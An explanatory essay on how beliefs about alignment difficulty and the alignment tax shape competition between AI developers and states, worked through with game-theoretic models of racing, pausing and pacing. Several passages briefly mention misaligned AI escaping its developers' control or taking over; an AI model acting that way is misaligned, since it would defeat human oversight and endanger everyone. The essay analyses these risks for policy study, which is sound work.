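# How beliefs about alignment difficulty and the alignment tax shape the AI race

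## Alignment difficulty, the alignment tax and what is meant by a race

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Nobody knows how hard this will be for systems far more capable than people. The companies that do much of the research compete with one another, and so do the countries they are based in, which gives each of them a reason to hurry. Much writing on AI risk is about the concern that alignment may need years of patient work and that developers may feel they cannot take that long.

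Writers often handle the combination by splitting the future into worlds. In an "easy world" ordinary engineering is enough to align powerful AI, and in a "hard world" it is not. One then asks how likely a catastrophe is in each world and weights the answers by how likely each world is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lays out the general form of this reasoning in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). Carlsmith separates the "problem profile", meaning the technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, from the "competence profile", meaning civilization's capacity to respond. The overall chance of failure is then a sum over every level of difficulty *d*:

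$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_d P(d)\,P(\text{failure} \mid d)$$

The sum is sound, but its last term, the probability of failure in a hard world, depends on how developers behave there. They may have seen different experiments fail and spent different amounts on safety than developers in an easy world, and their governments may have passed different laws. If so, the race itself would differ, and the estimate should account for that. The easiest assumption, that the same companies are in the same hurry with the same safety budgets but face a harder problem, leaves out these differences.

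Such comparisons matter because, according to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, strategies that are necessary in an easy scenario can cause a catastrophe in a hard one.

### True and perceived difficulty

Alignment difficulty is the methods, effort and time needed to make a capable AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale for it that many people in the field now argue over. The scale runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famously difficult question in theoretical computer science, to "impossible".

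*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) gives rough figures for the labour behind the marks on Olah's scale, most of them estimates that its author obtained from language models. Making steam engines safe took some 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. P versus NP comes out at perhaps 6,000 to 60,000, hardly more than steam engines, so labour alone cannot explain its place at the upper end of the scale. It also needs an idea that nobody has had, which is why the definition of difficulty mentions method as well as effort. By the same rough reckoning, alignment research had absorbed between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years by early 2026, and the author guessed that the work was 10 to 20% done.

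Perceived difficulty is how hard an actor believes alignment to be. It can differ from the actual difficulty, vary between rivals and change quickly. In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. Alignment itself had not become several times easier that month, and other well-informed people did not change their views. Weeks earlier, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) had argued that the evidence did not rule out a problem on the scale of the Apollo programme.

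Strictly speaking, Dalrymple's figure is a perceived risk, an estimate of how likely catastrophe is. Perceived risk depends on how hard one expects people to try as well as on how difficult one thinks alignment is, so two people can agree about difficulty and still disagree widely about risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for instance, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, has written, in a line that Transformer quotes, that risk looks "very elastic to how much people try".

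The split between truth and belief has a neat formal version. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. A developer's safety *s*, meaning the odds that it does not cause a disaster, is

$$s = A\,X^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety and *p* is the performance of its system. The exponent *α* governs how quickly extra spending improves safety, and *θ* how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The factor *A* is the one to watch. A high *A* means that a given amount of spending buys a lot of safety, so it describes an easy world. In one version of the model the developers disagree about *A*, and each chooses its spending by its own belief. The true *A* then settles how often disasters happen, while the believed *A* settles what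 developers do. Lower the true value without anyone noticing, and every spending decision stays as it was.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, which some papers call the safety tax, is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Paul Christiano popularized the idea in a 2019 talk, *AI alignment landscape*, which divided the job of "making AI go well" into aligning AI systems, making them competent and coping with their effects on the world. Rohin Shah's summary of the talk defined the tax as the extra technical cost of safety and noted that Christiano applied it only to alignment. Making a system competent carries no such tax, presumably because developers want competence anyway.

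EA Forum's *Alignment tax* describes two ways Christiano saw of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by arranging for a group to accept it together. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, the developer loses all of the system's performance by aligning it.

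"Cost" covers several things that weigh differently on a company in a hurry. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022):

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned system. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one in order to match its unaligned counterpart, it needs twice the computing power to run, a tax of 100%.
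- A development tax is the effort and expense of doing the alignment work. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on.
- A time-to-deployment tax is delay. Turning GPT-3 into a sufficiently aligned product took OpenAI about nine months, and by 2022 a similar job took about three.

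In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) had already drawn much the same distinctions, asking whether a safe system can keep up with unsafe ones on performance, cost and date.

Alignment difficulty and the alignment tax are different, although both go up when alignment is troublesome. Suppose that alignment has a general solution which takes decades to find. Leike points out that humanity would have to find it only once, and that what would matter is whether it could muster the resources in time. The method might then add little to the cost of running a system, in which case the problem was hard but the lasting tax is small. Producing two answers and keeping the better one is the opposite case, because the method is easy to understand but doubles the running cost.

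A developer takes only the precautions that it knows about and thinks it needs. The alignment tax that developers actually bear may therefore be low even in a world where alignment is very hard, if nobody has found a method that works or noticed that the present ones don't. But some of the tax comes directly from the technical facts. Carlsmith counts among these facts how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI agent's reasoning legible to humans. So a quantity that Carlsmith describes as "set by Nature" already affects the competition between companies.

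### Three things called the race

Someone who says that "the race" would be the same in both worlds could mean any of three things by "the race".

People who speak of a race may mean the prize and the number of rivals. The size of the prize depends mostly on what a developer gains by being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list the usual advantages: patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and an early claim on scarce talent and hardware. They also acknowledge that latecomers have advantages too, such as free-riding on the leader's research, and that if being first is worth little, companies have less reason to skimp on safety. A race may also be perpetual, with each company trying to stay ahead for as long as it can.

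People who call AI development a race may mean competitive pressure. Allan Dafoe, director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, defines this as a slope, meaning how steeply a developer's probability of winning rises as it invests more in winning while its rivals' investment stays the same. The slope also measures how much a developer's chance of winning would rise if it cut caution, because it could put the money and time it saved into winning. The slope is flat when extra effort makes no difference, either because chance decides the outcome or because one developer is too far ahead to catch.

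In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance of all competitors. Suppose performance grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, as in one of their illustrations, and two evenly matched developers each spend 20% of their computing power on safety. If one of them halves that to 10%, the computing power behind its performance rises from 80 units to 90, its performance rises by about 6%, and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51.5%. If one developer instead starts with a 90% chance, the same cut raises its chance by only half a percentage point, and the laggard would gain about as little by making the cut itself. The prize and the number of rivals are the same in both cases, but the incentive to cut safety is nearly three times as great when the developers are evenly matched.

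The third possible meaning is race intensity, which is how fast and how incautiously developers actually proceed once each has responded to the others. This is conduct, whereas pressure is an incentive. For example, two evenly matched companies might each be able to raise their chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points by cutting caution. Both may decline if they believe the cut would noticeably raise the chance of a disaster that ruins them too. Both may instead cut caution, which returns each to a 50% chance of winning and leaves both less safe than before. Intensity can differ greatly between a world where alignment is easy and one where it is hard, even if the prize is the same.

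### Equilibrium, and what is set from outside

Race intensity results from many interdependent decisions. Economists have terms for such situations, which a coffee market can illustrate. Suppose that at a price of *P* dollars a bag, buyers want 100 − 10*P* bags and growers offer 20 + 10*P*. At 4 dollars, buyers want and growers offer 60 bags. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. Price and quantity are endogenous, meaning that buyers and growers determine them through their dealings. The weather is exogenous because it comes from outside the market and the market does not affect it.

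Then a frost destroys 20 bags' worth of supply, so growers offer only 10*P* bags. The price rises to 5 dollars, some buyers switch to tea, growers bring out more of what they have left, and 50 bags are sold. Someone who assumed the price would stay the same would have predicted 40 bags on sale, 60 wanted and a shortage of 20. Sales fall by only 10 bags, from 60 to 50, because the higher price offsets half of the lost supply.

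Alignment difficulty is like the frost, and race intensity is like the price. Assuming that the race would be just as intense if alignment were hard as if it were easy is like calculating the frost's damage at the old price. The comparison is limited because a higher price always offsets some of the loss in this market, whereas developers' reactions to a harder problem might reduce the harm, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Dafoe draws on the same body of theory in an interview, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, when he says that a social system may push back against an effort with equal, weaker or stronger force.

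Modellers partly choose what to treat as exogenous. Jensen and colleagues note that earlier models of AI races took developers' capabilities as given by nature. In their own model, developers buy computing power, so capability responds to its price. Assuming that the race is the same whether alignment is easy or hard is also a modelling choice, though people often make it without saying so.

### Four links between difficulty and competition

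The case against that choice rests on four causal links.

1. Perceived risk changes the wish to race. Winning is worth less to a developer that expects the winning system to escape its control.
2. The alignment tax changes the cost of caution. When an aligned system performs nearly as well as an unaligned one and arrives nearly as soon, a careful developer gives up little ground to its rivals.
3. Visible safety failures, meaning incidents that outsiders can observe and that change what they believe about difficulty, also change the rules. Askell and colleagues name burdensome regulation, litigation and lost reputation among the things a company risks by releasing an unsafe product.
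4. The race changes beliefs and the tax in return. A developer short of time may test less and so learn less about how hard its problem is, and competition also affects how much money and talent go into making safety cheaper.

Any of these links may be weak, and some may have the opposite effect. For example, a company that thinks alignment is hard may move faster because it fears that someone less careful will build advanced AI first.

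The true difficulty of alignment can affect competition only through evidence that people see or costs that they bear, so the list does not include it as a separate cause. Two worlds with the same evidence and the same costs will have the same race, even if alignment is manageable in one and hopeless in the other. The evidence so far may fit either world. Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in late 2025 that researchers could easily detect the kind of misaligned behaviour seen up to then, and that the problems he expected to be hard, such as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, had barely arrived. A steam-engine world and an Apollo world would look much alike at that stage.

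Interviewed about his relative optimism in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), Christiano said that people who were not worried then might well become worried as human-level AI drew closer. *How hard a problem is alignment* predicts that clear evidence would have large effects. Proof that alignment is an Apollo-sized problem would strongly motivate far more funding, and proof that it is closer to impossible would make an enforced pause the only rational course. How much protection such responses give depends on whether the evidence arrives while developers can still act on it.

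## How a higher perceived risk can turn a race into restraint

Fear of losing control of the winning system may slow a developer down, depending on how likely it thinks that outcome is and what it expects its rival to do. A small game with invented numbers shows how these two beliefs interact.

### A game with two developers

Two evenly matched developers each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or pause. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −6 to both, whichever one caused it. If both race, catastrophe has probability *p*, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, whose probability falls to 2*p*/3 because one racing project is less dangerous than two. If both pause, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning, so pausing has an expected value of 1/2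 for each.

A developer that races alone therefore gets 1 with probability 1 − 2*p*/3 and −6 with probability 2*p*/3, an average of 1 − 14*p*/3. The same arithmetic gives the other payoffs.

| What happens | Payoff to the developer | *p* = 5% | *p* = 15% | *p* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 1 − 14*p*/3 | 0.77 | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Both race | 1/2 − 13*p*/2 | 0.18 | −0.48 | −1.13 |
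| It pauses alone | −4*p* | −0.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Take a developer that expects its rival to pause. Pausing is its better reply once

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \ge 1 - \tfrac{14}{3}p, \quad\text{which means}\quad p \ge \tfrac{3}{28} \approx 10.7\%$$

If it expects its rival to race, racing is its better reply as long as

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{13}{2}p \ge -4p, \quad\text{which means}\quad p \le 20\%$$

When the perceived risk is below 10.7%, both developers race, because racing is better for each whatever the other does. Above 20%, both pause, because pausing is better whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, one where both race and one where both pause.

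These choices depend on *p*, the perceived risk. Two developers that put *p* at 9% will race. If both become convinced it is 25%, they stop racing, even though the prize and the rivalry have not changed.

The numbers are illustrative, and the thresholds are very sensitive to them. If each side lost 20 in a catastrophe instead of 6, the thresholds would be 3.6% and 7%. If each lost only 1, they would be 37.5% and 60%. The result also depends on racing alone being dangerous for the racer. If it were perfectly safe, it would always yield 1, compared with 1/2 from pausing together, and no value of *p* would make joint restraint stable.

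### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

At a perceived risk of 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would rather pause together than race together, but each gains by racing whatever the other does, so each ends up with a payoff of 0.18 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. A promise to pause is worth little because each developer would do better by breaking it, even if it were certain that the other would pause.

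At 15% the game is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Racing alone is now worth 0.30, less than the 0.50 from pausing together, so neither developer wants to exploit the other's restraint. Each would still rather race than be the only one to pause, so the only remaining reason to race is fear that the rival will. A change in belief can thus turn one game into the other by changing only whether racing alone is better than pausing together.

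Much of the debate about a race between states is over which of these games they are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. They accept the premise of those who favour racing, that the first state to have such a system gains a decisive military advantage, but argue that this premise should also make the race look dangerous. A system able to overwhelm every army would be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it. Gaining a decisive lead would probably require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or sabotage slow progress, and a sudden leap would leave little time to work out methods of control. Rivals might also attack the project before it succeeded, and if it did succeed, the few people in charge of it could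 overturn their own country's democracy.

The argument is conditional. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and someone who expects AI to spread gradually through many economies need not accept either half of the argument. Danger alone is also not enough to stop a state. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, because 10% is the smaller risk. Cooperation becomes attractive only if American restraint lowers the 20% by making Chinese restraint more likely.

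*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might assign and revises them argument by argument until they form the trust dilemma. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people in every cognitive field. The payoff numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Payoffs | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
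|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an advocate of racing sees them | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers the paper counts include takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls an aligned system, and preventive war. Even with these dangers included, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone has a payoff of 4, which is higher than the payoff for mutual restraint. The paper then considers that the leader might fail to dominate, because a rival might steal its model or sabotage its data centres, or because a small lead might not be decisive. Mutual restraint becomes better than racing alone only after the paper also adds what states could gain by cooperating.

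An actor could therefore come to believe that a joint race is very dangerous and still want to race. To prefer restraint, it must also think that racing alone is a bad option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are arguably too cautious here. They subtract the danger from the payoffs only when both sides race, though a misaligned system could also ruin a lone racer. Subtracting it in that case too, as the two-developer game does, would produce the trust dilemma at a lower level of perceived risk.

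There is a little evidence about what the developers prefer. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Hassabis answering "I think so" and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreeing. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Taken literally, these are the preferences of people in a trust dilemma. But the answers didn't commit either man to anything, and a company that meant to keep going while the others paused would also have had good reason to give them.

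### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe must look before two self-interested states stop racing to superintelligence. Their model has four main variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner leads the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
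- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* can be larger than that.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, governs how much a lead or a sprint affects who wins. The higher it is, the less either counts.

Each state chooses between a moratorium and a race. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win later, while one that races moves faster but accepts a 15% chance that its victory ends in catastrophe.

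The 15% is closer to a judgement than to the evidence-based estimate Roussel and colleagues call it. They cite median forecasts of around 5% for human extinction, a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes about that bad, and a figure of 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes from an older survey. None of these numbers measures the added danger of racing, though 15% falls within their range.

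The model produces four "worlds". For two evenly matched states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas in the paper's appendix give three of them, depending on *C*. When *C* is below about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome (Preemption). Between about 1.6 and 8.9, racing and pausing are both stable (Trust). Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

The fourth world, Subversion, requires unequal states. For example, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause. If the cost of catastrophe, *C*, is 2, the frontrunner pauses even when the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and has the most to lose from haste. The laggard races, because doing so against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. At the same cost of catastrophe, evenly matched states would be in the Trust world.

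Competitive pressure in the model depends on σ. When σ is 0.1, a state that races while an evenly matched rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. When σ is 0.2, racing raises that chance only to 68%, and the thresholds for *C* drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. States that doubt racing would work therefore need much less fear to hold back.

In this model, perceived risk can rise on its own only through *C*, the badness of a catastrophe, because the 15% probability of catastrophe also sets how much speed a racing state gains. Raising that probability to 30% cuts the lower threshold from 1.6 to 0.6, so states become willing to pause together at a lower *C*. But it also raises the upper threshold from 8.9 to about 21, because a rival's sprint becomes much harder to withstand. Raising danger and speed together therefore greatly widens the range in which either racing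 or pausing is stable.

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They point out that over 30,000 people signed the open letter of March 2023 asking for a six-month pause. Two months later, leading researchers and company chiefs signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In American polls that spring, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61% thought it posed risks to humanity. Governments followed with President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and a network of national safety institutes.

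This evidence is thin support for a trend said to be continuing in 2026. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and single polls cannot show a rise. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Setting up an institute to test models is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a race, so it is weak evidence about whether a government's *C* has passed any threshold. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published the 2023 letter.

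Another difficulty is that the model measures *C* relative to the value of winning. *C* can fall even as leaders grow more afraid of catastrophe, if the value they place on winning rises faster. One sign of this came in 2024, when a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The model also assumes that *C* is objective and that both states know it. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about *C* to future work, so the argument from perception depends on an extension of the model that does not yet exist.

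### Keeping pace with a moving safety threshold

Developers can race, stop, or slow down enough for safety research to keep up. The heads of several AI companies endorsed this third option, called "pacing", in September 2026. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government forcing them to.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a flat-out race), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. The firms face a hazard once the frontier passes it. This hazard is a chance of disaster per unit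 of time, and it may grow as the frontier pulls further ahead. Existing systems keep producing the hazard during a pause until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A<sub>i</sub>* whose rival has capability *A<sub>j</sub>* earns profits at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0$$

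Its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them by less, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

In the paper's pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance at speed *g*. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it unless the leader would lose too much by waiting. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the firms may keep racing, because the pause needed to return to safety would be long and itself dangerous.

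What happens depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to a firm as the actual race is. There are three regions:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

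A racing firm goes faster than a pacing one by 1 − *g*. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. When the hazard is below this boundary, the firms are better off racing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and neither would join even a perfectly enforceable pact to pace. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, so it does so only when the hazard it escapes exceeds that amount. Between the two boundaries, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither gains by slowing down while the other races.

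One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how narrow the margin between racing and slowing can be. They set α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 1/2, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and choose an effective hazard of 0.9. Against a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead would get 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing to the safe speed until the rival draws level and then racing again. It would get 0.3448 by racing throughout. Slowing would therefore earn it about 1.5% less, so it races.

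Faster safety progress favours pacing. With the same profit rates and a hazard of 0.3 wherever the frontier is above the threshold, only racing is stable when *g* is 0.5. When *g* is 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4 and both outcomes are stable. At 0.9, racing is no longer stable, because a firm that paces at nine-tenths of full speed gives up so little growth that even a modest hazard is worth avoiding. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, a shallow enough slope keeps racing stable even as *g* approaches 1.

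The effect of a harder alignment problem therefore depends on how firms perceive it. They move towards pacing if they notice a greater hazard, but towards racing if they notice slower safety research, because that makes pacing less attractive. Both could happen together. If a harder problem raised the hazard from 0.3 to 0.4 but slowed safety research enough to cut *g* from 0.9 to 0.5, firms that would have paced would race despite the greater danger.

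Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and where the threshold is, but real developers disagree about both. They also take *g* as given, so the firms cannot speed up safety research by spending more on it.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. AI companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* before a model becomes public and starts to produce profits and risk. A firm that stops pacing can then race for a time *L* before its rival finds out, gaining a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) that it keeps even if the rival starts racing in response. A longer lag increases this lead and weakens the threat of retaliation that was holding the firm back.

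Whether firms can sustain pacing when they learn what a rival is doing only after a lag depends on the hazard. Below the lower boundary, they cannot sustain it however short the lag. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper boundary, they can sustain it at any lag. In between, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α however far the frontier advances, they can sustain it only up to a critical lag. With the profit rates used above, *g* at 1/2, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the formula gives a critical lag of about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6 and about 0.61 when it is 0.9. The higher perceived hazard therefore lets firms tolerate a lag roughly seven times as long. To shorten the lag instead, Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on models before release. They name METR, an organization that tests AI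 systems for dangerous capabilities, as a candidate.

### When racing and restraint are both stable

Between the thresholds, what a developer believes about the technology no longer settles what it will do. It also needs a belief about its rival. In the two-developer game, let *q* be the probability that a developer gives to its rival pausing. Pausing is then the better choice if

$$q \ge \frac{3 - 15p}{13p}$$

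Higher perceived risk makes restraint easier by lowering the trust it requires. At a perceived risk of 12%, a developer needs to be 77% confident that its rival will pause before it will pause too. The required confidence falls to 38% at a risk of 15%, and to 13% at a risk of 18%. But two developers who agree that the risk is 15%, and would both much rather pause, will still race if each gives the other only a 30% chance of pausing.

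Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2 for a state that defects alone and 0 for the state it betrays. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff whenever the other side is more than 11% likely to cooperate. They conclude that an agreement could work even with quite poor inspection. But the threshold is sensitive to the betrayed state's payoff, and rises to 43% if that payoff is −5 instead of 0. A large loss seems plausible given their premise that the winner would have the loser at its mercy.

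They are also hopeful about inspection. Arms control often fails because the inspections needed to prove compliance would reveal military secrets. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other states can already see, and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. The distinction from civilian AI already looks doubtful, since the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell the general-purpose models that lead up to it.

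*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of Fudenberg and Koh's two papers, examines trust more closely. In its model, stopping is permanent, each firm learns of the other's stop only after a random delay, and either firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops. Two rational firms that would both like to stop can still race until disaster if they trust each other too little. For one set of illustrative values, with an average delay of two units of time, the paper's formulas imply that firms always race to ruin if each gives the other less than about a 9% chance of being rational. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria. Above 17%, two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever, and this becomes less likely the more they trust each other.

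These thresholds are low because disaster in the example is severe and fast. Surprisingly, better monitoring can make it harder for firms to stop together before it makes it easier. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to carry on until it finds out, and if both firms wait, neither stops. With the same values, firms that trust each other at 10% can stop together when news takes two units of time on average, cannot when it takes 1.25, and can again when it takes less than about 0.83. This effect is absent from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* because firms there can resume development and punish a rival that breaks away.

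Trust also responds to what actors do and say. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no rival is that certain. A state that starts racing causes the race it feared by persuading its rival that restraint is hopeless. In 2025 they denied that states were already racing to AGI, pointing to low government investment in frontier systems and to talent that still moved between countries. In October 2026 they and a co-author, Rendall, still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although American politicians and executives were by then speaking as though it were. If that judgement is right, such talk could lead both countries to abandon the better equilibrium of mutual restraint.

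Rendall and colleagues also doubt that governments perceive much risk, because policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Early success in aligning AI could make them complacent. Governments that perceive little risk would be below the lower threshold, where more trust would not help.

Disagreement between rivals has a similar effect. Suppose one developer in the two-developer game puts the risk at 5% and the other at 15%. The optimist races whatever its rival does. The other developer would pause if its rival did, but it would rather race than pause alone, so it races too. It would stop only if its estimate rose above 20%, and the optimist would then race alone. In some models, a higher risk that everyone accepts also fails to slow the race.

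## Why developers may keep racing when they think the risk is high

If a catastrophe would hit every developer equally, its size may not affect whether any of them wants to move first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) derives this result for two states, each deciding when to deploy AGI. The states can end up in what Tan calls a "suicide region", where each would rather deploy first than come second, even though it expects a net loss from deploying.

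### How a shared catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, the state that deploys first pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V*, of which its rival gets a share *S*. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states are ruined, at a cost of *D* each. The payoffs to the leader and the follower are

$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

A state wants to lead if *L* is greater than *F*. The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it vanishes when one is subtracted from the other:

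$$L - F = (1-2S)\pi V - I$$

For example, suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), deployment costs 1, the prize is 3 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe.

| Cost of ruin, *D* | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from coming second | Gain from moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | −1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | −0.6 | −2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | −18.6 | −20 | 1.4 |

With these numbers, a state prefers leading to following whenever the prize exceeds 1.25, regardless of *D*, the loss from ruin. Deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds a higher threshold, which is 3.75 when *D* is 10 and 26.25 when *D* is 100. The suicide region lies between 1.25 and the higher threshold.

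Tan stresses that this region widens as ruin gets worse. The prize that tempts the states to deploy stays at 1.25, so they deploy in the same circumstances as before, but in more of those circumstances they expect to lose by deploying.

Although the cost of ruin cancels out, its probability still affects a state's choice. If alignment looks harder and π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the prize needed to tempt a state doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, because the winner is less likely to collect it. Perceived difficulty therefore restrains the states a little, though hardly at all if the prize is many times the cost of deployment.

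Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike survives. Waiting then has a payoff of about zero, and only a first strike brings the risk of *D*. With the same numbers and *D* at 10, a state would be tempted to strike only if success were worth more than 3.75, and this threshold rises with *D*. The threat of destruction deters a nuclear power because waiting avoids it, but waiting does not protect a developer in Tan's race, because the rival deploys instead.

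### Whether one's own haste adds to the risk

Tan's result depends on comparing two payoffs at the same moment, one from deploying now and one from letting the rival go first. Safety improves with time in the model, but π is the same in both cases. In effect, the rival is always about to deploy an equally dangerous system, so a state that holds back loses the prize without making anyone safer.

Suppose instead that the rival would take longer and that its system would be safe with a higher probability, π′. With *S* still at zero, the comparison becomes

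$$L - F = \pi V - I - (\pi' - \pi)D$$

and the cost of ruin matters again. If π′ is 0.85 in the example above, a state no longer wants to move first once *D* exceeds 28. A safety gain of five percentage points is then enough to deter it, even though it gets none of the prize by waiting.

A developer that races can also add a second dangerous system to its rival's. In the earlier two-developer game, a second racing project raised the risk by half, which is why both developers paused once they put the risk above 20%. If one racer were as dangerous as two, a developer that expected its rival to race would race at any risk short of certainty. But pausing together would still be stable at any risk above about 7%, because a developer whose rival pauses can avoid the catastrophe by pausing too. With cancellation, high risk therefore no longer guarantees restraint, but developers that trust each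 other can still pause.

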